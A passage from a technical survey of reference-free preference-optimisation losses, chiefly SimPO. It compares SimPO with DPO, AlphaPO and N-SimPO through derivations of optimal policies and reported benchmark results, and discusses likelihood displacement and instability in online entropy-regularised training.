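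Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) raise a similar worry in *REFA*. They find that average uncertainty per token falls as responses grow longer in the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, so shorter responses tend to have a lower average log-likelihood. Because the loss lowers the scores of rejected responses, they argue, a model can reduce the loss by ending bad answers early instead of learning what is wrong with them. However, training cannot change the length of a rejected response in a fixed dataset, only how likely the model is to stop at each point. To discourage early stopping, they add a penalty on the probability of the token that ends a response. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the full method reached a length-controlled win rate of 52.2% on AlpacaEval 2, but it also trains on whole sets of responses, so the score does not measure how much harm the shortcut did.

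### Length normalisation with a reference policy

Nothing in the calculation depends on the absence of a reference. If DPO's score is divided by length, its optimum becomes

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp( |y| (r(y) − c)/β ),

and the matching objective is (E[|y| r] − βKL)/E|y|. This is the KL-regularised counterpart of reward per token. It reduces to DPO's objective, up to a scale on β, when all responses have the same length.

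*Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, gives length-normalised DPO as the preference loss, with β = 5. The stated reason is that summing over tokens makes the reward gap partly reflect length, not that the loss follows from an RL objective. A variant in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also divides by length. Unlike SimPO, it keeps the reference policy and gives each pair a margin that depends on the strength of the preference.

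Length normalisation helps less when a reference is present. Zhao and colleagues added it to DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 41.9% to 44.3% while the average response length fell from 2,169 to 1,942. Without it, SimPO lost 9.6 and 13.0 points on the two Mistral models. The models and data differ, but the smaller gain for DPO is consistent with the rank correlations Meng and colleagues measured between a response's length and its average log-likelihood on held-out data. The correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO with length normalisation. DPO's reference offsets part of the effect of length.

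The optima predict the same order for the two versions of SimPO. Without length normalisation, equally good responses must have equal total log-likelihoods, so a longer one must have a higher average log-likelihood per token. With length normalisation, equally good responses have equal averages, so any remaining correlation between length and average log-likelihood has to come from the rewards or from incomplete training.

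Dividing by length does not improve results in every experiment. When Huang and colleagues added it to their token-weighted loss on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose slightly, from 60.8% to 62.0%, but the win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 52.1% to 44.6%. They suggest that pursuing reward per token undermined total reward. Arena-Hard has no correction for length, so a judge that prefers longer answers could produce the same pattern. The runs also differed in β, which they had to raise from 0.005 to 2.0 for the comparison.

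### What the margin does to the fit

SimPO without its margin therefore has an RL objective, and it beat DPO on both Mistral models. On Mistral-Instruct, it gained 13.8 points over the starting model, compared with 15.0 for full SimPO. Full SimPO is harder to call an RL method because the margin changes the relation between preferences and scores.

Suppose people prefer A to B with probability p. With unlimited data, the pair appears in both orders, with A as the preferred response in a share p of cases. If d is A's score minus B's, SimPO's average loss on the pair is

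−p log σ(d − γ) − (1 − p) log σ(−d − γ).

Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = (1 + e^(d − γ)) / (1 + e^(−d − γ)).

The left side is the odds that A wins. When γ is zero, the right side is e^d, so d is the logarithm of the odds, which the Bradley-Terry model equates with the difference in reward. A positive margin makes d larger in magnitude for the same odds, unless the odds are even. The next table uses γ = 1.4, within the range of 0.5 to 1.5 that Meng and colleagues recommend.

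| Odds that A wins | Difference in reward | Fitted gap in score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 2.14 |
| 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 3.49 |
| 27 to 1 | 3.30 | 4.66 |

The weakest preference in the table more than doubles, whereas the strongest grows by less than half. Because the stretch differs between pairs, it can't be absorbed into β, and the fitted gaps are inconsistent with one another. Suppose A beats B with odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C with the same odds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A then beats C with odds of 9 to 1. The scores would have to put A above B by 2.14, B above C by 2.14, and A above C by 3.49, but the first two gaps add up to 4.27, so no single score for each response fits all three pairs.

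The minimiser cannot fit all three pairs exactly, so it depends on how often each pair occurs in the data. If all three pairs are equally common, the gaps between neighbours are 1.96 and the gap between A and C is 3.91. As comparisons of A with C become very rare, the gaps between neighbours approach 2.14. People's rewards are the same in both cases, so any objective built only from those rewards and the policy has the same optimal policy in both. SimPO's minimiser differs between the two cases, so the correspondence fails.

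Fixing the frequencies in advance, say at one third for each pair, does not save the correspondence for objectives that consist of expected reward plus a term in the policy alone, if their optimum is unique and changes smoothly with the rewards. For any such objective, a small rise in A's reward must change B's probability by exactly as much as the same rise in B's reward changes A's, because both changes equal the same second derivative of the objective's best attainable value. For SimPO with β = 1, γ = 1.4, one-token responses and the preferences above, the first change is −0.147 per unit of reward and the second is −0.144. The difference is small, but it rules out every objective of this form. With γ = 0 the two changes agree.

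In practice, most pairs have a single label, so the best fit is an infinite gap between the two scores whatever the margin. The margin still affects the size of the updates, because each pair is weighted by σ(γ − d), where d is the current gap. With γ = 1.4, a pair with equal scores has a weight of 0.80, compared with 0.50 without a margin, and a pair that the policy already separates by 1.4 has a weight of 0.50 instead of 0.20. Training therefore keeps widening gaps that would otherwise get smaller updates, which is the purpose of a margin in a classifier.

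### The margin as home advantage or as a tie

SimPO's formula for the probability of a win, σ(d − γ), always gives an advantage of γ to the response that lost. Meng and colleagues note that a constant of this kind is called home advantage in work on the Bradley-Terry model, where it accounts for home teams winning more often than their strength alone predicts. But the home team is known before the match, while the losing response is known only once the pair is labelled. The same pair can be labelled differently in two records, which gives the advantage to A in one and to B in the other, so the margin does not describe a fact about either response.

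A preference model that allows ties is a closer match. If A and B have equal scores and γ is 1.4, the formula gives each a probability of about 0.20 of winning, which leaves 0.60 unassigned. The Rao-Kupper model, which extends Bradley-Terry to allow ties, assigns the missing probability to them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) applies this model to DPO. The loss for a clear win is −log σ(d − α), where the constant α governs how common ties are. This loss has the same form as SimPO's, but pairs that annotators judged equal have a separate loss term, which is lowest when d is zero.

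With the tie term and unlimited data, fitting such a model recovers the true differences in reward if people's judgements follow the model. A reference-free loss of this kind could therefore have both a margin and an RL objective. SimPO keeps the formula for wins but has no term for ties, so it can overestimate the difference in reward. Suppose the true difference is 1 and α is 1.4. Then A wins 40% of comparisons, loses 8% and ties in 52%. Discarding the ties leaves odds of 4.8 to 1, and SimPO with γ = 1.4 fits a gap of 2.76 instead of 1.

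### The margin as a stand-in for the reference

Another possibility is that γ approximates m, the margin that the reference policy supplies in DPO's loss. It cannot replace m exactly. The condition that Richardson and colleagues set on the data implies that margins from a fixed reference add up along a chain of preferences. Two steps with margin γ would give a margin of 2γ between the first and last responses, but SimPO uses γ for every pair. Reversing which response is preferred also changes the sign of m but not of γ. If a pair appears in both orders, a fixed reference can give both the same margin only if that margin is zero.

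In *AlphaDPO*, the later version of their α-DPO paper, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) address the related question of why a uniform reference would treat winners and losers differently. They answer that a reward model's scores decide which responses become winners. This explains where the labels come from, but the labels don't change the probability that a uniform distribution assigns to a text.

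A more modest defence holds that the reference term in DPO varies so little that a constant could replace it. Çağatan and Akgün measured this term, log( π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ), while training Pythia 1B, a small open model, with DPO on a summarisation dataset, and found that its batch averages stayed within a fairly narrow range. They conclude that, in training on a fixed dataset, a reference model may mainly supply a bounded margin and do little to control the distribution of responses.

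The defence needs the term to be nearly constant from one pair to the next, and averages over a batch are weak evidence for this because they hide the variation between pairs. If the term had a standard deviation of 16 across pairs and a batch held 64 independent pairs, the batch averages would have a standard deviation of only 2. A narrow range around zero would not support a positive γ either. A positive γ can match the average only if the reference gives preferred responses the higher likelihood on average, which the plot by Wu and colleagues gave little reason to expect. Çağatan and Akgün themselves say that a reference may set smaller margins for easy pairs and larger ones for hard pairs, which a fixed margin cannot do.

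An experiment by Zhao and colleagues bears on whether the two margins do the same job. They imagine a "good policy" for which the preferred response's average log-likelihood exceeds the rejected one's by a constant on every pair, and blend it with the ordinary reference. The imaginary policy never has to exist, because the blend enters the loss only as

αβ × (the reference's difference in average log-likelihood) + (1 − α)γ.

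At α = 0 this is SimPO's margin, and at α = 1 it is length-normalised DPO's. An intermediate α worked better than either extreme. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, blending the two raised the length-controlled win rate of length-normalised DPO from 44.3% to 47.5% when GPT-4 was the judge, but only from 61.4% to 61.9% when a Llama model was. Combining γ with the reference term should help little if γ merely imitates it, so the result suggests that each contributes something the other lacks, although tuning an extra parameter would also help somewhat on its own.

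Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, regard the difference as an advantage of SimPO. They argue that the reference term can mislead when the responses in a dataset come from another model, so replacing it with a constant makes training more robust to noisy preferences. Preferring γ for this reason means no longer treating it as an approximation to the reference term.

### Changing the shape of the reward

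Gupta, Tang and colleagues go on to ask whether the logarithm in SimPO's score is itself the best choice. Their method, AlphaPO (unrelated to α-DPO), replaces the score with

β ( 1 − p^(−α) ) / α,

where p is the exponential of the average log-likelihood, as in ORPO. As α approaches zero this becomes β log p, which is SimPO's score. At α = 1 it is β(1 − 1/p), and at α = −1 it is β(p − 1). A larger α makes the score steeper where p is small. When p falls from 0.2 to 0.1, for example, the score falls by 0.69β at α = 0, by 5β at α = 1 and by 0.1β at α = −1.

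Gupta, Tang and colleagues borrowed the form from work that replaces the KL penalty in DPO's objective with other measures of divergence. In that work, α has to lie between 0 and 1 for the normalising constant to cancel. They drop this restriction, add length normalisation and do not derive the result from an objective.

Without a margin, the loss still corresponds to an RL objective for any α of zero or more. The method that produced the brevity bonus works for any logistic loss whose score s rises with the response's probability and has no lower bound. The objective is expected reward minus the sum, over all responses, of the area under the curve of s from 0 to π(y). Its derivative with respect to π(y) is r(y) − s, so at the maximum every score equals the reward minus the same constant, as the loss requires. For one-token responses, using the logarithm as s gives entropy, and using ORPO's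 log-odds gives the objective found earlier. Correspondence with some RL objective therefore does little to distinguish one loss from another, since a designer can hardly avoid it without adding a margin or changing the logistic function.

The shape of the score determines which policy is optimal. For the three responses of the running example, with β = 1, one token each and no margin, SimPO's optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 57%, 29% and 14%. At α = 1 the optimum is flatter, with probabilities of 41%, 32% and 26%. Negative values of α cause a different problem, because the score then has a lowest possible value. At α = −1 two scores can differ by at most β, so with β = 2.5 the loss without a margin cannot represent odds above about 12 to 1.

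Gupta, Tang and colleagues found that a slightly positive α worked best in their experiments. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlphaPO had a length-controlled win rate of 45.4%, compared with 42.1% for SimPO and 39.2% for DPO. On Gemma-2-9B, its win rate was only slightly higher than SimPO's (74.1% against 73.7%), and it scored three points below DPO on Arena-Hard.

A better optimum may explain the gains, but α also changes how much each pair influences training. In a toy calculation, Gupta, Tang and colleagues compare a pair that the policy already ranks correctly with the same pair in the wrong order. At α = 0, the gradient is 1.26 for the correct order and 3.41 for the wrong one. At α = 1, the values are 0.44 and 46.77, so nearly all of the gradient comes from the wrongly ranked pair. They trained for one epoch, so the models stopped well short of any optimum. They also used a positive margin throughout,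 so the loss had no RL objective of the strict form.

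## Whether trained models behave as the proposed objectives predict

The correspondences so far describe the policy that a loss would reach with unlimited data on every pair. In practice, training makes one or a few passes over a fixed dataset and stops well short of that policy. The rival explanations of why SimPO works still lead to different expectations. If it works because of the maximum-entropy objective, the loss that matches that objective exactly should work well, and so should direct training on reward plus entropy. If it works because of the starting model, the data and the small training steps, it should fail when those conditions change, whatever its objective.

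### One loss with three references

Liu and colleagues ran the most closely controlled test on fixed data. They trained a chat version of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with three losses that differ only in the reference. The first was DPO, which uses the starting model as the reference. The second was the bare likelihood loss, which has no reference. The third used the starting model's probability for a response when the prompt is removed, which measures whether the text is fluent but not whether it answers the question. The table gives the results for each loss at its best β.

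| Training | AlpacaEval 2 score | Pairs ranked correctly by likelihood | Average output length | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205.0 | – |
| DPO | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359.4 | 0.01 |
| Bare likelihood loss | 12.84 | 69.7% | 744.5 | 100 |
| DPO with a prompt-free reference | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389.3 | 0.01 |

These are length-controlled win rates for a small model from 2023, so they are now useful only for comparison with one another. The bare likelihood loss improved the starting model, but by less than the other two losses did, and its answers were about twice as long as DPO's. This weak result is hard to reconcile with either main account of reference-free losses, because the bare likelihood loss has an exact maximum-entropy correspondence and also ranked the most preference pairs correctly.

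Liu and colleagues traced the extra length to the token that ends a response. DPO lowered the probability of this token more than that of any other common token. The bare likelihood loss gave the token more extreme probabilities than DPO did, but distinguished less between the endings of preferred and rejected responses. With the prompt-free reference, answers were close in length to DPO's. A reference that only favours fluent text therefore seems enough to limit length.

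DPO's lead depends on tuning. At β = 0.1, the value earlier projects had used, it scored 14.03, only 1.2 points above the bare likelihood loss. At β = 0.005 it scored 12.36, slightly below the bare likelihood loss.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the bare likelihood loss needed a very large β because higher entropy helps to prevent degeneration. A simpler explanation is that a large β may keep the model usable by nearly ending the updates early. The gradient weights each pair's update by σ(−βd), where d is the preferred response's log-likelihood minus the rejected one's. At β = 100, the weight is 50% for a tie but only 0.7% once d reaches 0.05, which is tiny given that the log-likelihoods can run to hundreds. A pair's updates therefore nearly stop almost as soon as the model ranks it correctly. With DPO at β = 0.01, the gap in log(π/π_ref) has to reach about 500 before the weight falls that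 far.

In the same study, DPO only partly behaved as KL-regularised RL predicts, although nobody disputes that it corresponds to that objective. The objective's optimal policy is a reweighted copy of the reference, so a better reference should give a better model and justify staying closer to it. When Liu and colleagues used a stronger Mistral model as the frozen reference, the score rose from 16.25 to 20.25, close to the reference's own 20.55, and the best β rose from 0.01 to 1, as predicted. But when the reference was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scored 34.40 by itself, the trained model reached only 15.37. They conclude that a reference helps only if it resembles the model being trained, a condition that does not appear in the objective.

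### SimPO's lead over DPO

Meng and colleagues reported the opposite ranking. Their reference-free method, SimPO, beat DPO in all four of their main settings, by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 1.2 to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. The two studies are compatible, since SimPO without length normalisation also lost to DPO. SimPO's advantage comes from the normalised loss, which has a different optimum from the one Liu and colleagues derived.

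SimPO's lead over DPO narrowed when Meng and colleagues improved the data by using a stronger reward model to label the responses of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With a correction for length, SimPO scored 53.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 48.2%. Without it, both scored 47.5%. They remark that the choice of algorithm matters less when the starting model is strong and the data is good.

SimPO's divergence from the starting model stayed small even without a KL penalty. Meng and colleagues attribute this partly to a small learning rate and varied data. They used learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ and made a single pass over the data. In the two settings that started from an instruction-tuned model, that model had also written both responses in every pair, so training never had to raise the likelihood of text from another source.

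The effect of β is more informative than the size of the divergence. Under the maximum-entropy objective, a larger β spreads the optimal policy more evenly over all strings, which at the values in use moves it away from a fluent starting model. Under KL-regularised RL with the starting model as reference, a larger β keeps the policy closer to that model. Meng and colleagues found that raising β reduced the divergence for both DPO and SimPO, though less steeply for SimPO. In this respect, SimPO behaves as if it were regularised towards the starting model, although its loss has no such term.

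The gradient again explains this. SimPO's target gap in average log-likelihood between the preferred and rejected responses is γ/β, so with γ fixed, a larger β means a smaller target gap and weaker updates once the model has reached it. The target gap was 0.3 in the later Llama-3 run, with β = 10 and γ = 3, compared with 0.8 in the Mistral-Base run.

However, Meng and colleagues measured the divergence on preferred responses from held-out data, whereas KL-regularised RL averages it over the policy's own responses. A model that had begun to write strange answers could still have a low divergence from its starting point on those preferred responses. They acknowledge that, without explicit regularisation, SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model's answers degenerate.

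### Later comparisons

In more recent experiments, whether SimPO or DPO did better depended on the model. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, tuned the two methods separately on three models. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO beat DPO by 26.3% to 23.7% with Mistral-7B-Instruct and by 26.7% to 21.7% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With OLMo-7B-SFT, a weaker model, SimPO scored 5.2%, barely above the starting model's 4.5%, while DPO reached 9.0%. SimPO did best on OLMo with the smallest learning rate, margin and β they tried.

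In *SLIME*, Afanasyev and Iov (2026) found worse results on three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on a third of UltraFeedback, then ran preference training on the rest.

| Model | Benchmark | After SFT | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | MT-Bench | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Arena-Hard | 7.5 | 11.1 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | MT-Bench | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 |
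| Qwen3-4B | Arena-Hard | 32.1 | 39.0 | 25.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | MT-Bench | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 |
| Gemma3-4B | Arena-Hard | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 |

SimPO scored below the SFT model in three of the six comparisons, and on Gemma3-4B it almost completely failed Arena-Hard. These results are weak evidence of how well SimPO can perform, because Afanasyev and Iov were promoting a rival method, trained small added matrices instead of all the weights, and used one SimPO setting throughout, with a margin of 0.2. The results are better evidence that SimPO can perform very badly without tuning.

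Çağatan and Akgün ran the offline experiments most relevant to the maximum-entropy question. They trained Pythia 1B with SimPO on TL;DR, a dataset of posts and short summaries. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works for DPO on this task, SimPO overoptimised at every margin, and the likelihoods of the responses fell to extremely low values. Larger margins made this worse. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO trained well. The loss and any objective behind it were the same at both learning rates, so the learning rate itself must account for the difference.

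### When both likelihoods fall

The falling likelihoods in those runs are an instance of likelihood displacement. A preference loss depends on the gap between the likelihoods of two responses, and that gap can widen while both responses become less likely. The gradient pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down, but the two usually share much of their wording and style, and the same network weights produce both. An update that makes the rejected response less likely therefore often makes the preferred one less likely too.

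For example, suppose two 200-token responses both start with an average log-likelihood of −1.0 per token. If training takes the preferred one to −1.5 and the rejected one to −2.3, the gap is 0.8, which meets SimPO's target in the Mistral-Base run. Yet the preferred response has become less likely by a factor of e^100, or about 10^43. When Meng and colleagues raised γ, the average log-likelihood of preferred responses also fell, and eventually the model degenerated.

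Im and colleagues illustrate the problem with three responses, A, B and C, and a single preference for B over A. In their example, the likelihoods of A and B both fall. C's likelihood must then rise by exactly the amount they lose, because a language model's last step, the softmax, makes the probabilities of all responses add up to one at every point in training. Their account is slightly inaccurate in saying that C's likelihood stays the same and that C then gains because the total has shrunk.

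| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A and B both fall | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Total of A and B unchanged | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

B is twice as likely as A in both of the last two rows, so the two policies have the same DPO loss and the same bare likelihood loss.

When a pair of real responses becomes less likely, the lost probability is itself negligible, because any particular 200-token text was already extremely improbable. The harm comes from the many similar texts that also become less likely. Meng and colleagues suspect that this is one reason models get worse at maths, since a good answer and a bad one can differ by a single digit. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score fell from 68.7% to 50.7% after SimPO and to 49.8% after DPO. In the later run with better labels, SimPO scored 55.7%, or 64.1% with an SFT term that directly raises the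 likelihood of preferred responses.

### A penalty on the pair's total

The remedy that Im and colleagues propose is a penalty for changing the pair's total likelihood. They add to the loss

λ ( log[ (p_w + p_l) / (q_w + q_l) ] )²,

where p_w and p_l are the exponentials of the two responses' average log-likelihoods, as in ORPO, and q_w and q_l are the same quantities under the starting model. The penalty is zero when the totals match. They call the resulting methods N-DPO and N-SimPO. N-DPO also divides DPO's score by length.

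They present this as normalising the implicit reward, but the penalty keeps the average of p over the two responses close to its value under the starting model. This does not conserve probability, which the softmax already does, because p is a typical probability per token, not the probability of a response. For example, if two 100-token responses start with p = 0.5 each and end with 0.7 and 0.3, the penalty is zero, although their combined probability has grown by a factor of about 2 × 10^14. The penalty is a new kind of anchor, and since q comes from a frozen reference policy, N-SimPO is no longer reference-free.

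The next table gives the scores without and with the penalty. The last column is the average change from the starting model on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Change on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | DPO | 23.66 → 25.48 | −2.80 → −0.98 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | SimPO | 26.34 → 26.05 | −3.27 → −3.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DPO | 21.72 → 24.97 | −3.25 → +3.04 |
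| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | SimPO | 26.74 → 25.54 | +1.14 → +3.69 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | DPO | 8.96 → 9.88 | −1.58 → +0.72 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | SimPO | 5.15 → 8.70 | −0.73 → −4.81 |

DPO improved on both measures with all three models. Length normalisation accounts for some of this improvement, since the penalty alone added 0.7 to 1.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 in a separate comparison. SimPO gained on one measure and lost on the other with Llama and OLMo, and lost slightly on both with Mistral. If the lack of an anchor were SimPO's main weakness, one would expect SimPO to benefit more than DPO, which already has a reference.

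The likelihood curves for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show a similar difference. With the penalty, DPO kept preferred responses about as likely as they were at the start. For SimPO, the penalty barely changed the likelihood of preferred responses, and rejected responses became less likely than without it. On Llama and OLMo, SimPO's best learning rate at the same β was about three times higher with the penalty than without it. This fits the idea that a small learning rate provides some regularisation, because a model regularised in another way can tolerate larger steps.

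### A few tokens account for much of the fall

Im and colleagues then looked at which tokens lose likelihood. After DPO training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens' log-likelihoods had changed by less than 2.5. But the largest drop within a response was typically about 10, which makes that token roughly 22,000 times less likely. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the 5% of tokens that fell most account for about 68% of the net fall in log-likelihood under DPO and about half of it under SimPO, by the averages they report.

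Many of these outliers are full stops, commas, line breaks and words such as "the" and "and". Im and colleagues argue that this is why answers can improve while likelihoods fall, since most tokens hardly change. A response's average log-likelihood may therefore be a poor measure of how much of the text has changed.

Large gradients on unlikely tokens are a probable cause. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) measured the gradient of each token's log-likelihood while training Llama-3-8B with SimPO. Most gradients were small, and the few very large ones were mainly on tokens to which the model gave a low probability. ConfPO therefore trains only on tokens whose probability is below the average for the response.

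Im and colleagues describe a token's gradient as inversely proportional to its likelihood, which overstates the effect. With a softmax, the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability, so it is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 0.999 for one with a probability of 0.001. The rarer token's gradient is about ten times as large, whereas inverse proportionality would make it 900 times as large. But the gradient doesn't shrink as a token becomes rarer still, so an unlikely token in a rejected response can keep losing probability for as long as its pair has any weight in the loss.

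The penalty reduced the outliers on Llama, but with DPO on Mistral, the average fall among outlier tokens grew from 4.1 to 6.0, and the largest from 22.6 to 40.3. N-DPO still scored higher than DPO on Mistral, so reducing the outliers cannot explain all of its gains.

### Training on the model's own samples

All of these experiments used responses fixed before training. Çağatan and Akgün studied what happens when the model generates its own responses and directly receives a reward plus an entropy bonus. They reasoned that if SimPO is an offline form of maximum-entropy RL, the online form might be able to replace KL-penalised RL.

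The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summarisation task. A reward model scored each summary, and the experiments added the length-normalised bonus, −(β/|y|) log π(y|x), to this reward, with β from 0.01 to 0.5. The policy was updated with RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), an RL algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the average of the others. As the previous section showed, training with this bonus tends towards the optimum of SimPO without a margin. A comparison used the same pipeline with an ordinary KL penalty at β = 0.05 instead. GPT-4o-mini judged the trained models' summaries against the dataset's reference summaries.

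| Model | Entropy bonus, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, lower learning rates | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Overoptimised | Stable at 10⁻⁷ | Stable |
| 2.8B | Overoptimised | Overoptimised at 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Stable |
| 6.9B | Overoptimised | Stable at 10⁻⁷ | Stable |

Every model trained with an entropy bonus overoptimised at the learning rate that worked well with the KL penalty, whatever the coefficient. The 2.8B model still overoptimised at a twentieth of that rate and never outperformed its SFT starting point.

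The successful runs are equally strong evidence against the idea that entropy protects the policy. At 10⁻⁷, the 1B model improved on its starting point about as much with the entropy coefficient set to zero as with the entropy bonus included. The bonus shrank during training in the stable runs and grew in the overoptimised ones. That correlation alone proves little about cause, because a policy that drifts into strange text will usually give its own responses lower probabilities, which raises the bonus.

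Çağatan and Akgün also tracked the KL divergence from the starting model. With the KL penalty, it grew at first and then rose only slowly. With the entropy bonus, it kept growing at a roughly constant rate in the 1B and 6.9B models. The 2.8B model reached similar divergences but overoptimised severely, so no single level of divergence was safe for all three models.

The divergence between the policy at one update and the next also rose under the entropy bonus, even in runs that looked healthy early on, whereas the KL penalty kept it bounded. To test whether the algorithm was the cause, Çağatan and Akgün tightened the limit on how much each update could change the policy from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001, but the 2.8B model still drifted and overoptimised.

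### Reversing the sign

Çağatan and Akgün also tested an entropy penalty in place of the entropy bonus, leaving the rest of the pipeline unchanged. At 10⁻⁶, where the bonus had always failed, the 1B model trained stably with penalty coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1, and at 0.05 its win rate was competitive with the KL penalty's. A coefficient of 0.01 constrained the policy too little, and coefficients of 0.2 or more stalled its training.

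They take this as a sign that the entropy bonus itself contributes to the instability. It may, but the result at 0.01 suggests a simpler explanation, which is that training was already too unconstrained when the coefficient was so small that the objective was almost entirely reward. At this learning rate, the 1B model seems to need some constraint, which an entropy penalty can provide but an entropy bonus does not. Testing whether the bonus is worse than no regulariser would require a run at the same learning rate with a coefficient of zero.

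Reversing the sign of the entropy term did not fix the 2.8B model's failures, so the sign cannot fully explain them. Small coefficients stopped the reward from improving, and larger ones led to overoptimisation much like that under the entropy bonus.

### Where each term pulls

A single sampled response can show the difference between the two regularisers. Suppose the policy generates two kinds of 50-token summary. In an ordinary summary, each token typically has a probability of 0.5 under both the policy and the starting model. In a strange one, which the reward model scores too highly, each token typically has a probability of 0.05 under the policy but only 0.0001 under the starting model.

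A KL penalty leaves the ordinary summary's score unchanged but lowers the strange one's by β × 50 × ln 500, or about 311β, which is 15.5 at β = 0.05. The length-normalised entropy bonus adds 0.69β to the ordinary summary's score and 3.00β to the strange one's, so the strange summary gains more, by 0.12 at β = 0.05 and by 1.15 at β = 0.5.

The entropy bonus pushes the policy towards an even spread over all text, regardless of the starting model's probabilities. As the strange summary becomes common, its bonus shrinks, which discourages the policy from repeating it. Another strange summary that is still rare then gets a larger bonus.

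The experiment also weighted the KL penalty and the entropy bonus unequally. The penalty was summed over all the tokens of a summary, while the bonus was averaged over them. For summaries of about 50 tokens, the same coefficient therefore gave the bonus roughly a fiftieth of the weight. Even the largest coefficient, 0.5, was well below the 2.0 to 2.5 that Meng and colleagues recommend for SimPO, although the two reward scales are not directly comparable. The bonus unsurprisingly made little difference at the small coefficients. A stronger bonus might have had more effect, but its form gives no reason to expect that it would have kept the policy near the starting model.

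### Whether the failures count against the maximum-entropy view

Çağatan and Akgün state most of the limits of this evidence. They ran each configuration once, on one task and one family of models. They also tried a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue but dropped it because they could not reproduce DPO's results on it. Using a single seed is a particular problem for the 2.8B model, which did worse than both the smaller and the larger one. Its failures at all six coefficients may not be independent confirmation, because those runs presumably shared a starting model and a reward model, and a quirk in either could have affected them all. Çağatan and Akgün describe their account of the mechanism as correlational.

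Even if the results hold up, they don't disprove the mathematical correspondence, which concerns the reward behind people's preferences. The online runs instead maximised the output of a reward model, which is reliable only near the responses it learned from. With a perfect reward, maximum-entropy RL might not have overoptimised in this sense, though its optimum would still have the problem with nonsense.

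The experiments do undermine the use of the correspondence to explain SimPO's success. Adding entropy regularisation directly did not stabilise training, and the stable runs did not need it, which is not what we would expect if it kept SimPO stable. Çağatan and Akgün reach a similar conclusion, attributing SimPO's offline success to implicit stabilisers, namely the fixed dataset, the fixed target margin and a controlled learning rate.

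The margin fits poorly in that list, because a larger margin made overoptimisation worse in their own offline runs at 10⁻⁶, and SimPO also works, though less well, without a margin. The dataset is a better candidate. Offline training directly raises the probability of collected responses only, so it never rewards a strange summary that the model has just invented. This protection is limited, however, because fixed data do not determine where the probability lost in likelihood displacement goes.

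The evidence most directly supports the learning rate as the explanation for the failures. On Pythia 1B, the only model size at which Çağatan and Akgün tried both offline SimPO and online maximum-entropy RL, both methods failed at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and worked at a lower one. They base their contrast between offline success and online failure mainly on the 2.8B model, for which they report no offline SimPO runs.

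## What is lost when the objective is unspecified

A stated objective lets an analyst predict some things about a model before it is trained. How much SimPO's users lose depends on which of these predictions can't be made for SimPO and how accurate they are for DPO, which allows them.

### The optimum and the settings

An analyst can calculate the optimal policy for DPO from the rewards and the reference policy. The optimal policy can also be calculated for SimPO without its margin, and it is the one that earns the most reward per token, including the entropy bonus. With the margin, the policy that minimises SimPO's loss also depends on how often each pair of responses occurs in the data. Two teams that asked the same people to compare the same pairs, but in different proportions, would therefore be training towards different policies.

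An objective also gives its settings a meaning. In KL-regularised RL, β is the reward needed to offset one unit of divergence from the reference. SimPO's β and γ have no such interpretation when used together, and Meng and colleagues tuned them by hand for each model. The last column of the table shows how many times as probable the preferred response's tokens must be as the rejected response's, on geometric average, to meet the target.

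| Setting | β | γ | Target gap, γ/β | Factor per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.23 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.13 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.75 |

The target gap varies almost sevenfold across the four models. Similarity between responses written by the same model does not by itself explain Mistral-Instruct's small gap, because Llama-3-Instruct also wrote both responses in each of its pairs, and its gap is nearly five times as large. Anyone training a fifth model would therefore have to search again. The margins 0.3 and 1.6 are the two ends of the range that Meng and colleagues searched, so the best margins may lie even further apart.

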